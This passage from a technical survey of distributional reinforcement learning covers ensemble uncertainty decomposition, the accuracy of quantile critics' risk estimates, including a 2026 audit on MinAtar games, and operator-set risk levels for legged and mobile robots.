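For the epistemic part, a program calculates how much the networks differ on each quantile and averages the results. For the aleatoric part, it first averages the networks' values for each quantile and then measures how spread out those averages are. Here is the calculation for two networks with two quantiles each:

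| | Lower quantile | Upper quantile | Variance over the quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Network B | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| Average of A and B | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Variance across A and B | 4 | 4 | |

The epistemic part is 4 and the aleatoric part is 16. They add up to 20, the variance of all four numbers. Clements and colleagues prove that the two parts always add up to the total variance.

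The table also shows the problem with using a single network. A's own variance is 4 and B's is 36, both far from 16. Their average, 20, is also too high. Clements and colleagues prove that this bias is always upward unless the networks differ only by a constant shift. If B's quantiles were 8 and 12, for example, each network would have a variance of 4, and so would their average.

This bias is relative to the networks' average, which may itself be wrong. After the agent makes three safe trips through the passage, every network that fits the data well will underestimate the spread of returns there.

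Clements and colleagues treat the networks as samples from a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of weights is given the data. Estimating the two parts accurately would take many samples, so they derive formulas that need only two networks. The epistemic estimate is half the average squared difference between the networks' quantiles, and the aleatoric estimate is the covariance of their quantiles. For A and B, these formulas give an epistemic part of 8 and an aleatoric part of 12, instead of 4 and 16. The total is still 20, but the epistemic part is larger because the formulas treat A and B as two draws from a larger population, and two draws tend to lie closer to their own average than to the population's.

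The two-network estimates are right on average over many pairs, but the estimate from a single pair can be far off. Using more quantiles reduces this noise only if the errors in different quantiles are unrelated. If both networks overestimate every quantile, their outputs will seem to agree. In a test on a simple regression problem, networks with 10 neurons per layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor uncertainty estimates. With 100 neurons per layer, the estimates came close to those from an ensemble of 20 networks.

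Averaging quantiles can also hide a disagreement about how likely a crash is. If one network estimates the crash probability in the passage at 0 and another at 0.2, their averaged quantiles are 0 for fractions up to 0.2 and 10 above that, although no trip through the passage can return 0. The decomposition then gives an aleatoric variance of 16 and an epistemic variance of 20. If the true crash probability is 0.1, halfway between the two estimates, the variance due to chance alone is 36.

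For a cautious user with β = 0.1, averaging the quantiles gives a CVaR of 0, while pooling the two distributions, which makes the probability of a crash 0.1, gives a CVaR of −10. Pooling never gives a higher CVaR than averaging, so it is the safer way to combine the critics.

### Separate settings for the two uncertainties

An agent with both estimates can respond to each differently, as Clements and colleagues' UA-DQN does. For each action, UA-DQN subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation from the mean return, then draws a score from a normal distribution centered on the result, with variance proportional to the epistemic estimate. It takes the action with the highest score. λ controls the agent's caution about chance, and a separate setting controls how strongly its lack of knowledge leads it to explore.

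The test environment was a small grid world with a cliff. A route along the ledge has a mean return of 4.8, but wind blows the agent off with a probability of 5%. A safer route always returns 4. With λ = 0.5, the agent learned to take the safe route. A version that used one network's spread as its aleatoric estimate also learned this, but it took longer and fell more often while learning. This version probably overestimates the safe route's risk until it has tried that route often enough.

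In UA-DQN, ignorance makes an action more attractive, which is useful during training. A deployed robot usually needs the opposite response.

#### Ensemble quantile networks

Hoel and colleagues treated both kinds of uncertainty as reasons for caution. Their method, ensemble quantile networks (EQN), trains ten IQN-type quantile networks. Each new experience enters each network's replay buffer with probability one half, so the networks learn from different data. Each network's output is also the sum of a trained part and a fixed random part. Training compensates for the random part where there are data, but elsewhere the random parts make the networks' outputs differ.

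After training, the user sets one limit on the standard deviation of the averaged quantiles and another on the standard deviation of the networks' mean returns. If either standard deviation exceeds its limit for the chosen action, a backup policy takes over.

The limit on disagreement misses some of what Clements and colleagues measure. Networks A and B both have a mean of 6, so their disagreement is zero by this test, even though one estimates the lower quantile as 4 and the other as 0. An agent with a low β would need to detect this kind of disagreement about the lower quantile.

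Hoel and colleagues tested their agents in a simulation of a 12-metre truck crossing an intersection where obstacles hide some of the traffic. Every second, the agent chooses whether the truck should stop, keep its speed or go. The agent gets a reward of 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss. The backup policy stops the truck if it can still stop before the intersection, and otherwise follows the agent's choice. The other cars don't react to the truck, which makes collisions more common than they would be on a real road. Hoel and colleagues trained each type of agent five times and tested every agent on 1,000 episodes.

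In light traffic, a single quantile network trained at β = 1 crashed in 10.8% of episodes and took 15.8 seconds to cross. One trained at β = 0.5 crashed in 0.1% and took 24.0 seconds, because it slowed down until it could see the crossing road. The table shows results for denser traffic.

| Agent | Setting | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantile network | β = 1 | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
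| | β = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| | β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| | β = 1, chance limit 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| | β = 1, chance limit 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| EQN (all at β = 1) | No limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| | Chance limit 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| | Chance limit 1 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| | Chance limit 1.5, disagreement limit 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

For a single network, limiting chance and training with a low β both reduced collisions to 0.2%, but the truck with the limit crossed about six seconds faster. Hoel and colleagues point out that the limit can be changed after training, whereas their agent must be retrained for each β. A risk-conditioned policy such as RC-DSAC avoids this retraining. Unlike the limit, it also needs no backup policy, which is hard to design for some tasks. The limit applies to the standard deviation, so a chance of an unusually good outcome can also trigger it.

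The limit on disagreement helped even in ordinary traffic. With it, EQN had no collisions and took only 1.7 seconds longer, while the truck needed 24 seconds longer to avoid all collisions with the chance limit alone. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks still disagree about them when training ends.

They then tested unfamiliar situations by raising the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 m/s, the maximum in training, to as much as 25 m/s. The truck started near the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the result. Without a limit on disagreement between the networks, collisions rose considerably as the cars got faster, but a strict limit prevented this increase. In one example, the truck would have pulled out in front of a car travelling at 23 m/s, but the networks disagreed enough for the backup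 policy to stop the truck.

But more runs timed out without the truck crossing. Stopping was also safe in this test, whereas a robot that meets something unfamiliar at high speed may have no safe response.

An ensemble can perform well in familiar situations and still fail to detect unfamiliar ones. Hoel and colleagues varied the number of networks and the size of the random parts in a simpler ensemble without quantiles. In familiar traffic, these changes made fairly little difference, with collisions staying between 1.5% and 3.0%. But when there were too few networks or the random parts were too small, the ensemble failed to recognize many of the fast cars as unfamiliar. Detecting unfamiliar situations also takes more computing. Training took 96 hours for EQN, compared with 24 for a single quantile network.

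#### Continuous actions

*Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta, 2022) extended the decomposition to continuous actions. Its algorithm, UA-DDPG, trains several actors and several quantile critics. Each actor maximizes a risk measure of the critics' averaged quantiles. When the critics disagree about a crash, this gives the more optimistic of the two CVaR scores described above.

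The algorithm uses the critics' disagreement to guide exploration. Finding the action with the greatest disagreement would take too long, so the algorithm starts from the actor's choice, calculates the direction in which disagreement rises fastest, and tries a few actions along that line. The agent can therefore explore actions it knows little about during training and still be cautious about chance afterwards.

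On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, UA-DDPG averaged a return of 1,675 with a risk-neutral objective and 1,742 with CVaR at β = 1/3. The same quantile method with one actor and one critic averaged 1,266. The gain from CVaR is about the size of its standard error over 20 runs, so most of the improvement over the single actor and critic came from the ensemble and its exploration.

UA-DDPG did less well on a power grid with random loads. It was well ahead after 4,800 steps, with a return of −48 compared with −123 for the ordinary version of the algorithm, but behind after 15,000 steps, with −46 compared with −27. Kanazawa and colleagues suspect that exploring by disagreement is harder when the environment is random.

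They recommend that high disagreement trigger a warning after deployment, but their experiments measure only learning and returns. They also propose training for many risk criteria at once, as RC-DSAC does. A user could then use β to set the agent's caution about chance and set a separate limit for disagreement, or have β fall automatically as disagreement rises.

An actor would also need training before it could respond to disagreement on its own. Switching to a backup policy when disagreement exceeds a limit is easier to add, because it leaves the actor unchanged.

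Quantile DSAC already has two critics, but it combines them by taking the lower value at every fraction. This is equivalent to subtracting half the gap between the critics from their average. The learned quantiles therefore reflect both chance and some pessimism about the critics' disagreement, which the user can't adjust separately.

Other methods extend this idea to larger ensembles. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalizes a version of soft actor-critic that uses the minimum of many critics' estimates. It builds a set of plausible values from those estimates and trains the policy to do well against that set. *RE-SAC* (2026) uses a soft actor-critic ensemble to separate the two kinds of risk in bus fleet control.

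### Hidden facts and randomized simulators

Whether more data can remove an uncertainty depends on what kind of data the agent can get. When Hoel's truck approaches the intersection, there either is or isn't a car behind the obstacle. More training episodes won't reveal whether the car is there, so the critic learns to treat it as chance, and β affects how the truck responds to it. A camera at the corner would remove the uncertainty.

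Treating the hidden car as chance works well for the agent's immediate decision. At β = 0.5, the truck slowed down and avoided nearly every collision in light traffic. But a quantile critic cannot distinguish a hazard the agent could check by looking from one nobody could predict, because the spread of returns is the same for both.

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that train on many versions of a game. The agent does not know which version it is playing, so the same state can lead to different returns. They count this variation as aleatoric uncertainty, and designed an agent that explores only where an ensemble of quantile critics disagrees. On Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, the agent's median score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN. Exploring by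 total uncertainty gave significantly worse results. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty therefore helped the agent learn, even with imperfect estimates, but the experiment did not test whether it makes a deployed agent safer.

Designers can deliberately turn lack of knowledge into chance by randomizing a simulator. If they don't know how slippery a real floor will be, they can vary the friction between training episodes so that the robot learns to cope with each value. Suppose 10% of simulated floors are slippery, and the robot always crashes in the passage on a slippery floor but never on a dry one. If the robot cannot sense the friction, its critic learns a crash probability of 0.1. With enough episodes, all the networks in an ensemble will converge to this figure, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

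The real building has only one floor, however, and nobody knows yet which kind it is. This makes no difference for a single trip, and the same β is appropriate, but it makes a large difference over ten trips. If each trip had an independent 10% chance of a crash, the robot would have a 65% chance of at least one crash but would almost never crash every time. With an unknown floor, it has a 90% chance of no crashes and a 10% chance of ten. A robot that remembered its first crash could avoid the other nine, but a critic whose only input is the current state would keep giving the passage the same score.

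Randomizing the simulation helps a cautious user because it makes the designer's uncertainty part of the learned distribution, where β can act on it. But it covers only the conditions the designer thought to vary, with probabilities the designer guessed. If slippery floors make up 1% of the simulation, even β = 0.1 gives them a weight of only 10%.

### Networks that agree and are all wrong

Agreement between networks is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate when they learn from the same target. For example, suppose a corridor leads to a loading dock the robot has hardly ever visited. One critic estimates the dock's return at 10 and another at −10. If both learn the corridor's value from the average of these estimates, both will estimate it at about 0. The robot then gets no warning in the corridor, and it may be too late to turn back by the time it reaches the dock.

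UA-DDPG has this problem because all its critics share one target. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their method also measures only uncertainty about the next target, not about the whole return. In EQN, however, each network learns from its own earlier estimates, so disagreement about the dock leads to disagreement about the corridor.

Zanger and colleagues keep the shared target but pass the uncertainty backwards explicitly. Their agent learns a separate estimate,

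uncertainty here = disagreement here + γ × uncertainty in the next state

where disagreement is the average Wasserstein distance between the critics' distributions. In the example, it is 20 at the dock. With γ at 0.99, the uncertainty in the corridor is then 19.8, even though the critics agree there.

They also combine the two types of critic from their earlier experiment, one that learns returns and one that learns probabilities, so that the critics are less likely to share errors. Because the two types extrapolate differently, a small ensemble can be varied enough to be useful. With four networks, their agent explored better than rival methods did with 20. On a hard exploration task, it failed in about half as many episodes as the rivals. The agent did clearly worse with only one type of critic or without the backward step.

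The two types of critic would still disagree somewhat even with unlimited data, though, because each can only approximate the true distribution. Zanger and colleagues show that giving the critics more quantiles and more possible returns reduces this disagreement.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues note that networks with identical starting weights would never disagree, however wrong they were. They therefore add the squared distance between the ensemble's mean and the training target to the epistemic estimate of Clements and colleagues. If all the networks estimate 6 and the target is 10, the epistemic estimate rises by 16.

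Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can help choose which past experiences an agent should train on again. A common method selects experiences with large errors, but this wastes training on random events that the agent can't learn to predict. Another method prioritizes experiences with high epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) relative to aleatoric uncertainty (chance). On 57 Atari games, it had a higher median score than the same ensemble of ten critics using the common method, though it did worse on a few games, including Breakout.

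The added term is of little use as a warning because the target includes the reward and the next state, which the robot learns only after acting. The term also puts some of the effect of chance back into the epistemic estimate. Even if the critic's mean of 8 for the passage is exactly right, a crash gives a squared distance of 324 and a safe trip gives 4. Over many trips these average 36, which is the variance due to chance alone.

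Another way to prevent false agreement is to push the networks apart during training. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes an ensemble of quantile critics for power grids, trained with an extra term that does this. But the amount of disagreement depends partly on the strength of that term, just as in EQN it depends on the size of the random parts. A designer therefore has to check the disagreement against situations known to be unfamiliar.

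Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, tested four ways of estimating uncertainty, each added to DQN, on three simple control tasks. The epistemic estimate of an ordinary ensemble did not fall as the agent gained experience during training. The ensemble was also poor at distinguishing normal states from pure random noise, which should be an easy test.

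Two other methods, deep kernel learning and an evidential network, detected the noise very well. Both convert the state into a short list of features, and their uncertainty estimates rise as those features move away from the ones in the training data. Of the two, only the evidential network separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It was also the only one of the four methods whose epistemic estimate fell during training.

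These results are consistent with the driving experiments. Charpentier and colleagues didn't test quantile critics, and their ensemble had no fixed random parts. Hoel and colleagues also found that detection gets worse when those parts are too small. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of quantile critics on Atari games, found that averaging five critics only partly corrected their main problem, misidentifying which actions are risky.

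## Whether the critic's risk estimates match real outcomes

A risk level only reweights the critic's quantiles, so it helps only if the critic is right about which action is riskier. If the critic wrongly gives the detour a worse tail than the passage, lowering β sends the robot into the passage. An error that shifts the quantiles of both routes by the same amount doesn't affect the choice between them.

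### Sources of error

*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides the error in a quantile critic's mean estimate into two parts. The first, finite-sample error, shrinks as the agent collects data. The second, fixed-point error, remains even with unlimited data because a finite set of quantiles leaves out part of the distribution, and the critic builds its next targets from that incomplete set.

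*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two states, A and B. Each visit to A gives a reward of 2, each visit to B gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent moves between the states at random, so its return from A is always below 20, which it could reach only by staying in A forever. But a critic with two quantiles assigns half the probability to a return of exactly 20. This happens because the target for A's upper quantile is 2 plus 0.9 times that same quantile, and the quantile matches its target only at 20.

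Reversing the signs of the rewards moves the error to the bottom of the distribution. The lower quantile then settles at −20, the worst conceivable return, and a cautious agent at β = 0.5 scores state A as if that return were certain. With 100 quantiles the overall fit is very good, but one quantile still sits at the impossible extreme. That quantile hardly affects the mean, but it alone determines the score at β = 0.01.

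Rowland and colleagues prove that the average error of the quantiles is at most 1/(2m(1 − γ)) of the range of possible returns, where m is the number of quantiles. With 200 quantiles and γ at 0.99, the bound is a quarter of the range. This is the worst case, and the error is smaller when the environment has little randomness. But CVaR at β = 0.1 averages only the lowest tenth of the quantiles, so if all the error lies there, the error in CVaR can be ten times the average error.

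Some quantiles have no single correct value. For example, a tenth of the passage's outcomes fall below any number between −10 and 10, so every number in that range is a valid 0.1 quantile. In a similar case, Rowland and colleagues observed that the estimates moved randomly within the valid range instead of settling.

These results assume a fixed policy, but a learning agent's policy keeps changing. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) describes a choice between a guaranteed return of 0 and a coin flip that returns 1 or −1, plus a tiny bonus either way. While the critic rates the coin flip slightly too low, the policy picks the guaranteed 0, and earlier states learn a distribution with no spread. After a small correction, the policy switches and those states have to learn the coin flip's distribution instead, although the mean barely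 changes. The paper proves that the mean estimates still converge but the distributions may not. *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces the instability in a small task with many equally good policies. Soft actor-critic's random policy changes more gradually than one that always takes the best action, which might help, but Bellemare and colleagues left that question open.

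### Too few bad outcomes

An event with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 tries, and a critic cannot learn the size of a loss that is missing from its training data. Even when the data include the event, few updates may involve it. Choi and colleagues draw 16 random quantile fractions of the next state's return for each target, so only about 15% of targets include one below 0.01.

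Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show that the largest error in any quantile shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n), where m is the number of quantiles and n is the number of samples for each state and action. Doubling the number of quantiles therefore requires about twice the data for the same accuracy. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove a similar rate for a critic that learns from one transition at a time. Extreme quantiles are pulled less strongly towards their targets, but their updates are also less noisy.

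Both proofs need a fixed policy, a finite number of states and rewards that vary smoothly. A fixed penalty of 10 points for a robot's collision does not meet the last condition. The errors are also measured from the fixed point, which may be wrong.

A critic that outputs M equally weighted values also cannot represent an event with a probability below 1/M, as Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) point out in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. In their tests, critics of this type needed about 2,000 values to locate a catastrophe with a probability of 0.005. RC-DSAC avoids this limit because its critic takes any quantile fraction as an input, but it still has to learn the lowest quantiles from rare events.

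Methods that learn from whole episodes waste even more data. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the usual approach for static CVaR, which samples a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst share β. At β = 0.05, it uses only five episodes from a batch of 100. The paper adds a quantile-based term that lets the policy learn from every episode. RC-DSAC's critic already uses every transition.

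Another remedy is to assume a shape for the tail. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) relies on a theorem that outcomes beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a known family of distributions. *EX-DRL* (2024) fits a distribution from this family to the worst losses in financial hedging and draws extra samples from it to train the low quantiles. This lets a critic extrapolate beyond the losses it has seen. The approach suits losses that vary continuously, as in finance, better than all-or-nothing events such as a robot collision.

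### Checks on an actor-critic

On four simulated movement tasks, Haußmann and Kandemir also trained soft actor-critic with an IQN critic, which is essentially the design of quantile DSAC. They froze each policy and compared the critic's distribution with measured returns. On HalfCheetah, the predicted spread was about twice the true one. The critic's central 80% range contained only 5% of the measured returns, mainly because the predicted mean was too low. They attribute this bias to taking the lower of two critics' estimates.

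The typical gap between predicted and measured quantiles was large even after the difference in means was removed: 0.7 true standard deviations on Ant, 1.1 on HalfCheetah, 4.0 on Walker2d and 10.4 on Hopper. This may be partly because returns vary little on these tasks, so a modest error is large when measured in standard deviations.

The accuracy of a critic's return estimates is a poor guide to how well the agent chooses actions. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) compares the mean estimates of five algorithms with measured returns. On Ant, the algorithm with the largest errors also earned the highest return. A user who lowers β needs to know whether the action that the critic rates as safer really is safer.

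### How the 2026 audit works

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Hari Prasad, July 2026) tests whether the critic's risk estimates match real outcomes. Prasad trained 33 agents, 15 with QR-DQN and nine each with C51 and IQN, on three games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. The games are partly random. For example, they sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

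The audit looks for states where the critic predicts a risk trade-off between its two best actions, meaning that one is better in bad outcomes and the other in good ones. It measures the size of a trade-off as

excess = average gap between the two quantile functions − difference between the two means

The quantiles for the passage and the detour differ by 16 over the worst 10% of outcomes and by 4 over the rest, so the average gap is 5.2. The means differ by 2, so the excess is 3.2. If one action were at least as good at every quantile, the excess would be zero, and no sensible risk measure could rank the other higher. A critic's error therefore counts in this audit only if it could change a cautious agent's choice.

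For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by predicted excess and picked 49 from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. The simulator then restarted from a saved copy of each of these, forced one of the two actions and let the agent play on. Repeating this 2,000 times per action gave a measured excess to compare with the predicted one.

A prediction counts as refuted if it exceeds the largest plausible value of the measured excess, given the number of rollouts. A trade-off counts as confirmed if the measured excess is larger than the difference that chance alone would produce between two halves of the rollouts for a single action. Both tests correct for the large number of states.

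Two earlier versions of the audit gave wrong results. In one, the saved copies included the simulator's random number generator, so every rollout from a copy replayed the same future, and all predicted risk looked false. In the other, Prasad used only 200 rollouts and a fixed threshold of 0.05. Two samples from the same distribution always differ a little, and with 200 rollouts this difference averaged about 0.07 in one highly variable Breakout state. That version confirmed two thirds of the predictions, but all of those confirmations were due to noise.

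### What the audit found

The table shows the share of predicted trade-offs in the top 2% that the rollouts refuted.

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After the correction, the audit confirmed no trade-offs in any of the 1,617 states from these agents. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet the critic predicted an excess of up to 0.44. These states made up a fifth of QR-DQN's top Breakout states.

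The test itself can produce high refutation rates, because only a large prediction can be proved too large, and ranking states by predicted excess selects the largest errors. Prasad therefore shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its audited states and repeated the test. The rollouts refuted 79% of the top predictions before shuffling and 81% after, so the critics matched predictions to states no better than chance.

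This comparison could hardly have come out otherwise, though. If almost no state contains a real trade-off, even a critic that recognized every real trade-off but also produced false alarms would do no better than its shuffled version. The near-zero correlation between predicted and measured excess has the same weakness. The MinAtar results are therefore strong evidence of false alarms but reveal little about whether these critics would miss real risks.

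A control task gives some evidence on real risks. The agent walks down a corridor and at each of ten steps chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus an amount it can see. Both options have the same mean, so every gamble with an amount above zero is a pure trade-off. With QR-DQN agents, the audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and in the other four the amount was zero. Predicted and measured excess had a correlation of 0.92, and choosing by the critic's CVaR picked the safer action at least 99% of the time. The results were almost as good when Prasad reduced the amounts to between 0.05 and 0.4.

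The audit can therefore detect real trade-offs, and a quantile critic can learn them. But each gamble's reward arrives immediately, so the critic trains on it directly instead of relying on its own estimates for later states. A robot entering a passage may crash several seconds later, which makes the risk harder to learn.

#### Choosing by the critic's CVaR

The rollouts also show which action had the better CVaR, whether or not there was a trade-off. Among the top 2% of states, Prasad kept those with a clear difference in CVaR and checked how often each of two rules picked the safer action. One rule uses the critic's CVaR at β = 0.1, and the other uses the critic's mean, which ignores risk.

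| Critic | Rule | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | CVaR | 81% | 34% | 52% |
| | Mean | 44% | 63% | 48% |
| C51 | CVaR | 65% | 28% | 36% |
| | Mean | 71% | 56% | 57% |

With QR-DQN, choosing actions by CVaR was clearly better in Breakout than choosing by the mean. The chosen action's CVaR fell short of the better action's by 0.20 on average, compared with 1.36 when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, choosing by CVaR was worse, with an average shortfall of 0.65 compared with 0.30. With IQN, choosing by CVaR also helped in Breakout, where it picked the safer action 79% of the time, compared with 42% for the mean. In Asterix, it picked the safer action less often than the mean did, 47% of the time compared with 73%.

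Each percentage in the table comes from only 14 to 35 states. In Seaquest, QR-DQN scored 34%. Coin flips would score that low or lower about 4.5% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the advice is worse than random. At β = 0.25 the score was 24%, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

The low scores for the mean suggest that the critics' errors were not limited to the tails. The audit found no sizeable trade-offs, so where the CVaRs differed a lot, the safer action should usually have had the better mean too. A critic with accurate mean estimates would therefore have picked the safer action most of the time.

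Prasad found no signal that a user could check in advance to judge whether the critic's advice was good. Agents with higher scores did not make better predictions. In Breakout, the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4 between 500,000 and 3 million training steps, while the refutation rate stayed between 81% and 88%. A designer therefore cannot assume that an agent that performs well has sound risk estimates.

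#### Causes and repairs

Agents that differed only in their random seed rarely made the same false predictions. For a typical top prediction, the other agents' predictions in the same state were only 3.8% as large. The errors therefore come from the training process rather than from the games.

C51 and IQN both gave many false alarms, even though C51 does not have the fixed-point problem of quantile learning and IQN has no fixed set of quantiles. Prasad therefore attributes the false alarms to what the three methods share, a neural network that learns from its own estimates while the policy changes. The inference is reasonable, but no experiment removed these factors one at a time. In a separate test, the same type of network could fit the true distributions when it trained on them directly, so its size and structure were not the obstacle.

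Prasad tried three repairs, with three agents or ensembles per game:

- Risk-sensitive training, in which QR-DQN chose actions and built targets by CVaR at β = 0.25, did not help. The rollouts refuted 88% to 98% of the top predictions and confirmed nothing.
- Averaging the quantiles of five critics reduced refutations from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, though none in the other games.
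- Recalibration used some of the rollouts to learn how predicted excess should translate into real excess. In the control task it corrected the sizes while keeping nearly all the real trade-offs. In MinAtar it shrank the top predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size and left no real trade-off among them.

Prasad concludes from the last result that the critic's spread contains no usable information about risk. But shrinking every prediction towards zero is nearly correct in games with almost no real trade-offs. A proper test of the conclusion would need an environment where real trade-offs are common and play out over several steps.

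The failure of risk-sensitive training matters most for RC-DSAC, which also trains its actor on a risk measure. False predictions differ greatly between seeds, so disagreement between critics might reveal them.

### Testing RC-DSAC

The audit covers agents that choose from a short list of actions in small games, and includes no actor-critic or policy with an adjustable risk level. Prasad also audited one ready-made QR-DQN agent on each of two full Atari games. The rollouts refuted all 14 top predictions in Breakout but only two of 14 in Seaquest. Those agents had trained without random repeats of their actions, so this is not a clean replication. The audit has one author, but the code, trained agents and raw returns are public.

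Choi and colleagues report collisions and rewards but do not compare the critic's quantiles with measured returns. Their best evidence is indirect. Collisions drop at lower β, which would be surprising if the low quantiles contained no information about crashes. But the average collision rate over many episodes can fall even if the critic is wrong in some of the most dangerous situations.

An equivalent test of RC-DSAC would have to change the audit. The robot has no fixed list of actions, so a natural comparison is between the actions the actor proposes at β = 0.25 and at β = 1 in the same situation. After either action, the robot should continue at β = 0.25, because the critic's estimates at that level assume it will. Each risk level therefore needs its own rollouts. The measured returns must also include the entropy bonus, and the robot must sample its actions from the policy, as it did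 in training.

Restarting the simulator is harder too. A saved state would have to contain the motion of the robot and every obstacle, the robot's history of observations, and the time between decisions, which varies from episode to episode. Even a perfect copy would fix the hidden obstacles in one place, whereas the critic's predicted distribution includes uncertainty about where they are. Prasad handled a milder version of this problem by saving as many as 16 visits to the same observation. A robot with 180 range readings almost never gets the same observation twice, so a tester would have to generate different placements of the hidden obstacles that fit what the robot has seen.

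Such a test would also cost far more than Prasad's, which used less than $9 of computing. With γ at 0.99, a rollout needs about 500 decisions before later rewards count for less than 1%. Running 2,000 rollouts for each of two actions in 49 situations at four risk levels would take 392 million decisions, nearly 80 times as many as Choi and colleagues used for training. The tester would also need several trained agents, because false predictions vary so much from one training run to the next.

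The test would need its own control, such as a passage with a known chance of a crash a few seconds after the robot enters. All of this is possible only in simulation, because nobody can restore the same moment thousands of times on a physical robot. With a physical robot, a tester could check the critic's predictions only against the few outcomes that occur.

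## Setting the risk level in operation and how behaviour responds

A person can set the risk level β before a job starts, or a program can adjust it from moment to moment. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, lowering β mostly reduced the robot's collisions. But cautious settings have also made other robots fail to carry out commands, leave their working area or crash more often.

### Levels set by a person

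In Distributional PPO, the quadruped controller of Schneider and colleagues, an operator or a planning program sends the risk level along with the desired speed and can change it while the robot walks. A novice can therefore steer the robot in a cautious mode, while an expert can still use its full abilities. During training, each command came with a random risk level between −1.5 and 1.5 on Wang's scale, where negative values are cautious. A fall with a 10% chance is treated as if its chance were 59% at −1.5 and 0.3% at 1.5.

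The robot learned in simulation on seven kinds of terrain, each with ten grades of difficulty. It senses its own motion and has a map of the ground heights around it. It earns reward for following the commanded speed and staying on its feet, and loses reward for energy use and the force of collisions.

Schneider and colleagues then steered one policy through a simulated obstacle course at different risk settings. The cautious robot walked slowly and came down steep stairs safely on every attempt, but it did not attempt a 55 cm barrier or an 85 cm pit. The risk-seeking robot attempted every obstacle and usually got over the barrier, but it fell on the stairs in most attempts and often crashed in the pit. In a larger simulated test, more risk-seeking settings followed the commanded speed more closely but ended more episodes early, and the return generally rose with caution. A version that used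 CVaR instead of Wang's measure performed worst in this test, which compared only one training run per method.

The policy also ran on a real ANYmal robot, which was commanded to walk up a step at 1.2 m/s. The table gives the number of attempts, calculated from the published percentages. A failure is an attempt in which the robot did not get up the step.

| Setting | 27 cm: refused | 27 cm: failed | 27 cm: succeeded | 41 cm: refused | 41 cm: failed | 41 cm: succeeded |
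|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (−1.5) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral (0) | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking (1.5) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The robot never climbed the 41 cm step at any setting, so refusing was the right choice. The cautious robot refused six times out of seven and the others never did, a difference too large to be luck. On the 27 cm step, however, the risk-seeking robot had the most successes and the fewest failures. With eight tries per setting, this could be chance, but hesitating at a step might also make a robot more likely to fail. An operator who cannot tell beforehand whether the robot can climb a step does not know which setting will lead to fewer failed climbs.

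Groom and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated Toyota robot with a wheeled base and an arm, giving the policy exact information about its surroundings. They then trained a second network to copy the policy's actions using images from a depth camera. Both networks take the risk level as an input. Over a wide range of test cases, the adjustable policy did about as well overall as risk-neutral ones. They suspected that competing reward terms were hiding the effect of the risk level, so they also ran 800 trials of one hard case, in which the robot had to pick up a cube near the limit of its reach.

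In that case, cautious settings improved the average return over the worst 20% of trials. Risk-seeking settings gave a higher mean return but more variable results, because the robot grasped the cube sooner but sometimes badly. The average over the worst trials is more direct evidence than a collision count, since it measures the bad outcomes that a cautious setting is supposed to improve. But it comes from a single case that the researchers picked for its difficulty.

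The effect weakened at both ends of the trained range, −1 and 1 on Wang's scale. This may be because the policy trained on neighbouring risk levels on only one side of each endpoint. The effect did not weaken for Schneider and colleagues' quadruped, even outside its trained range, so designers need to check the extreme settings of each policy.

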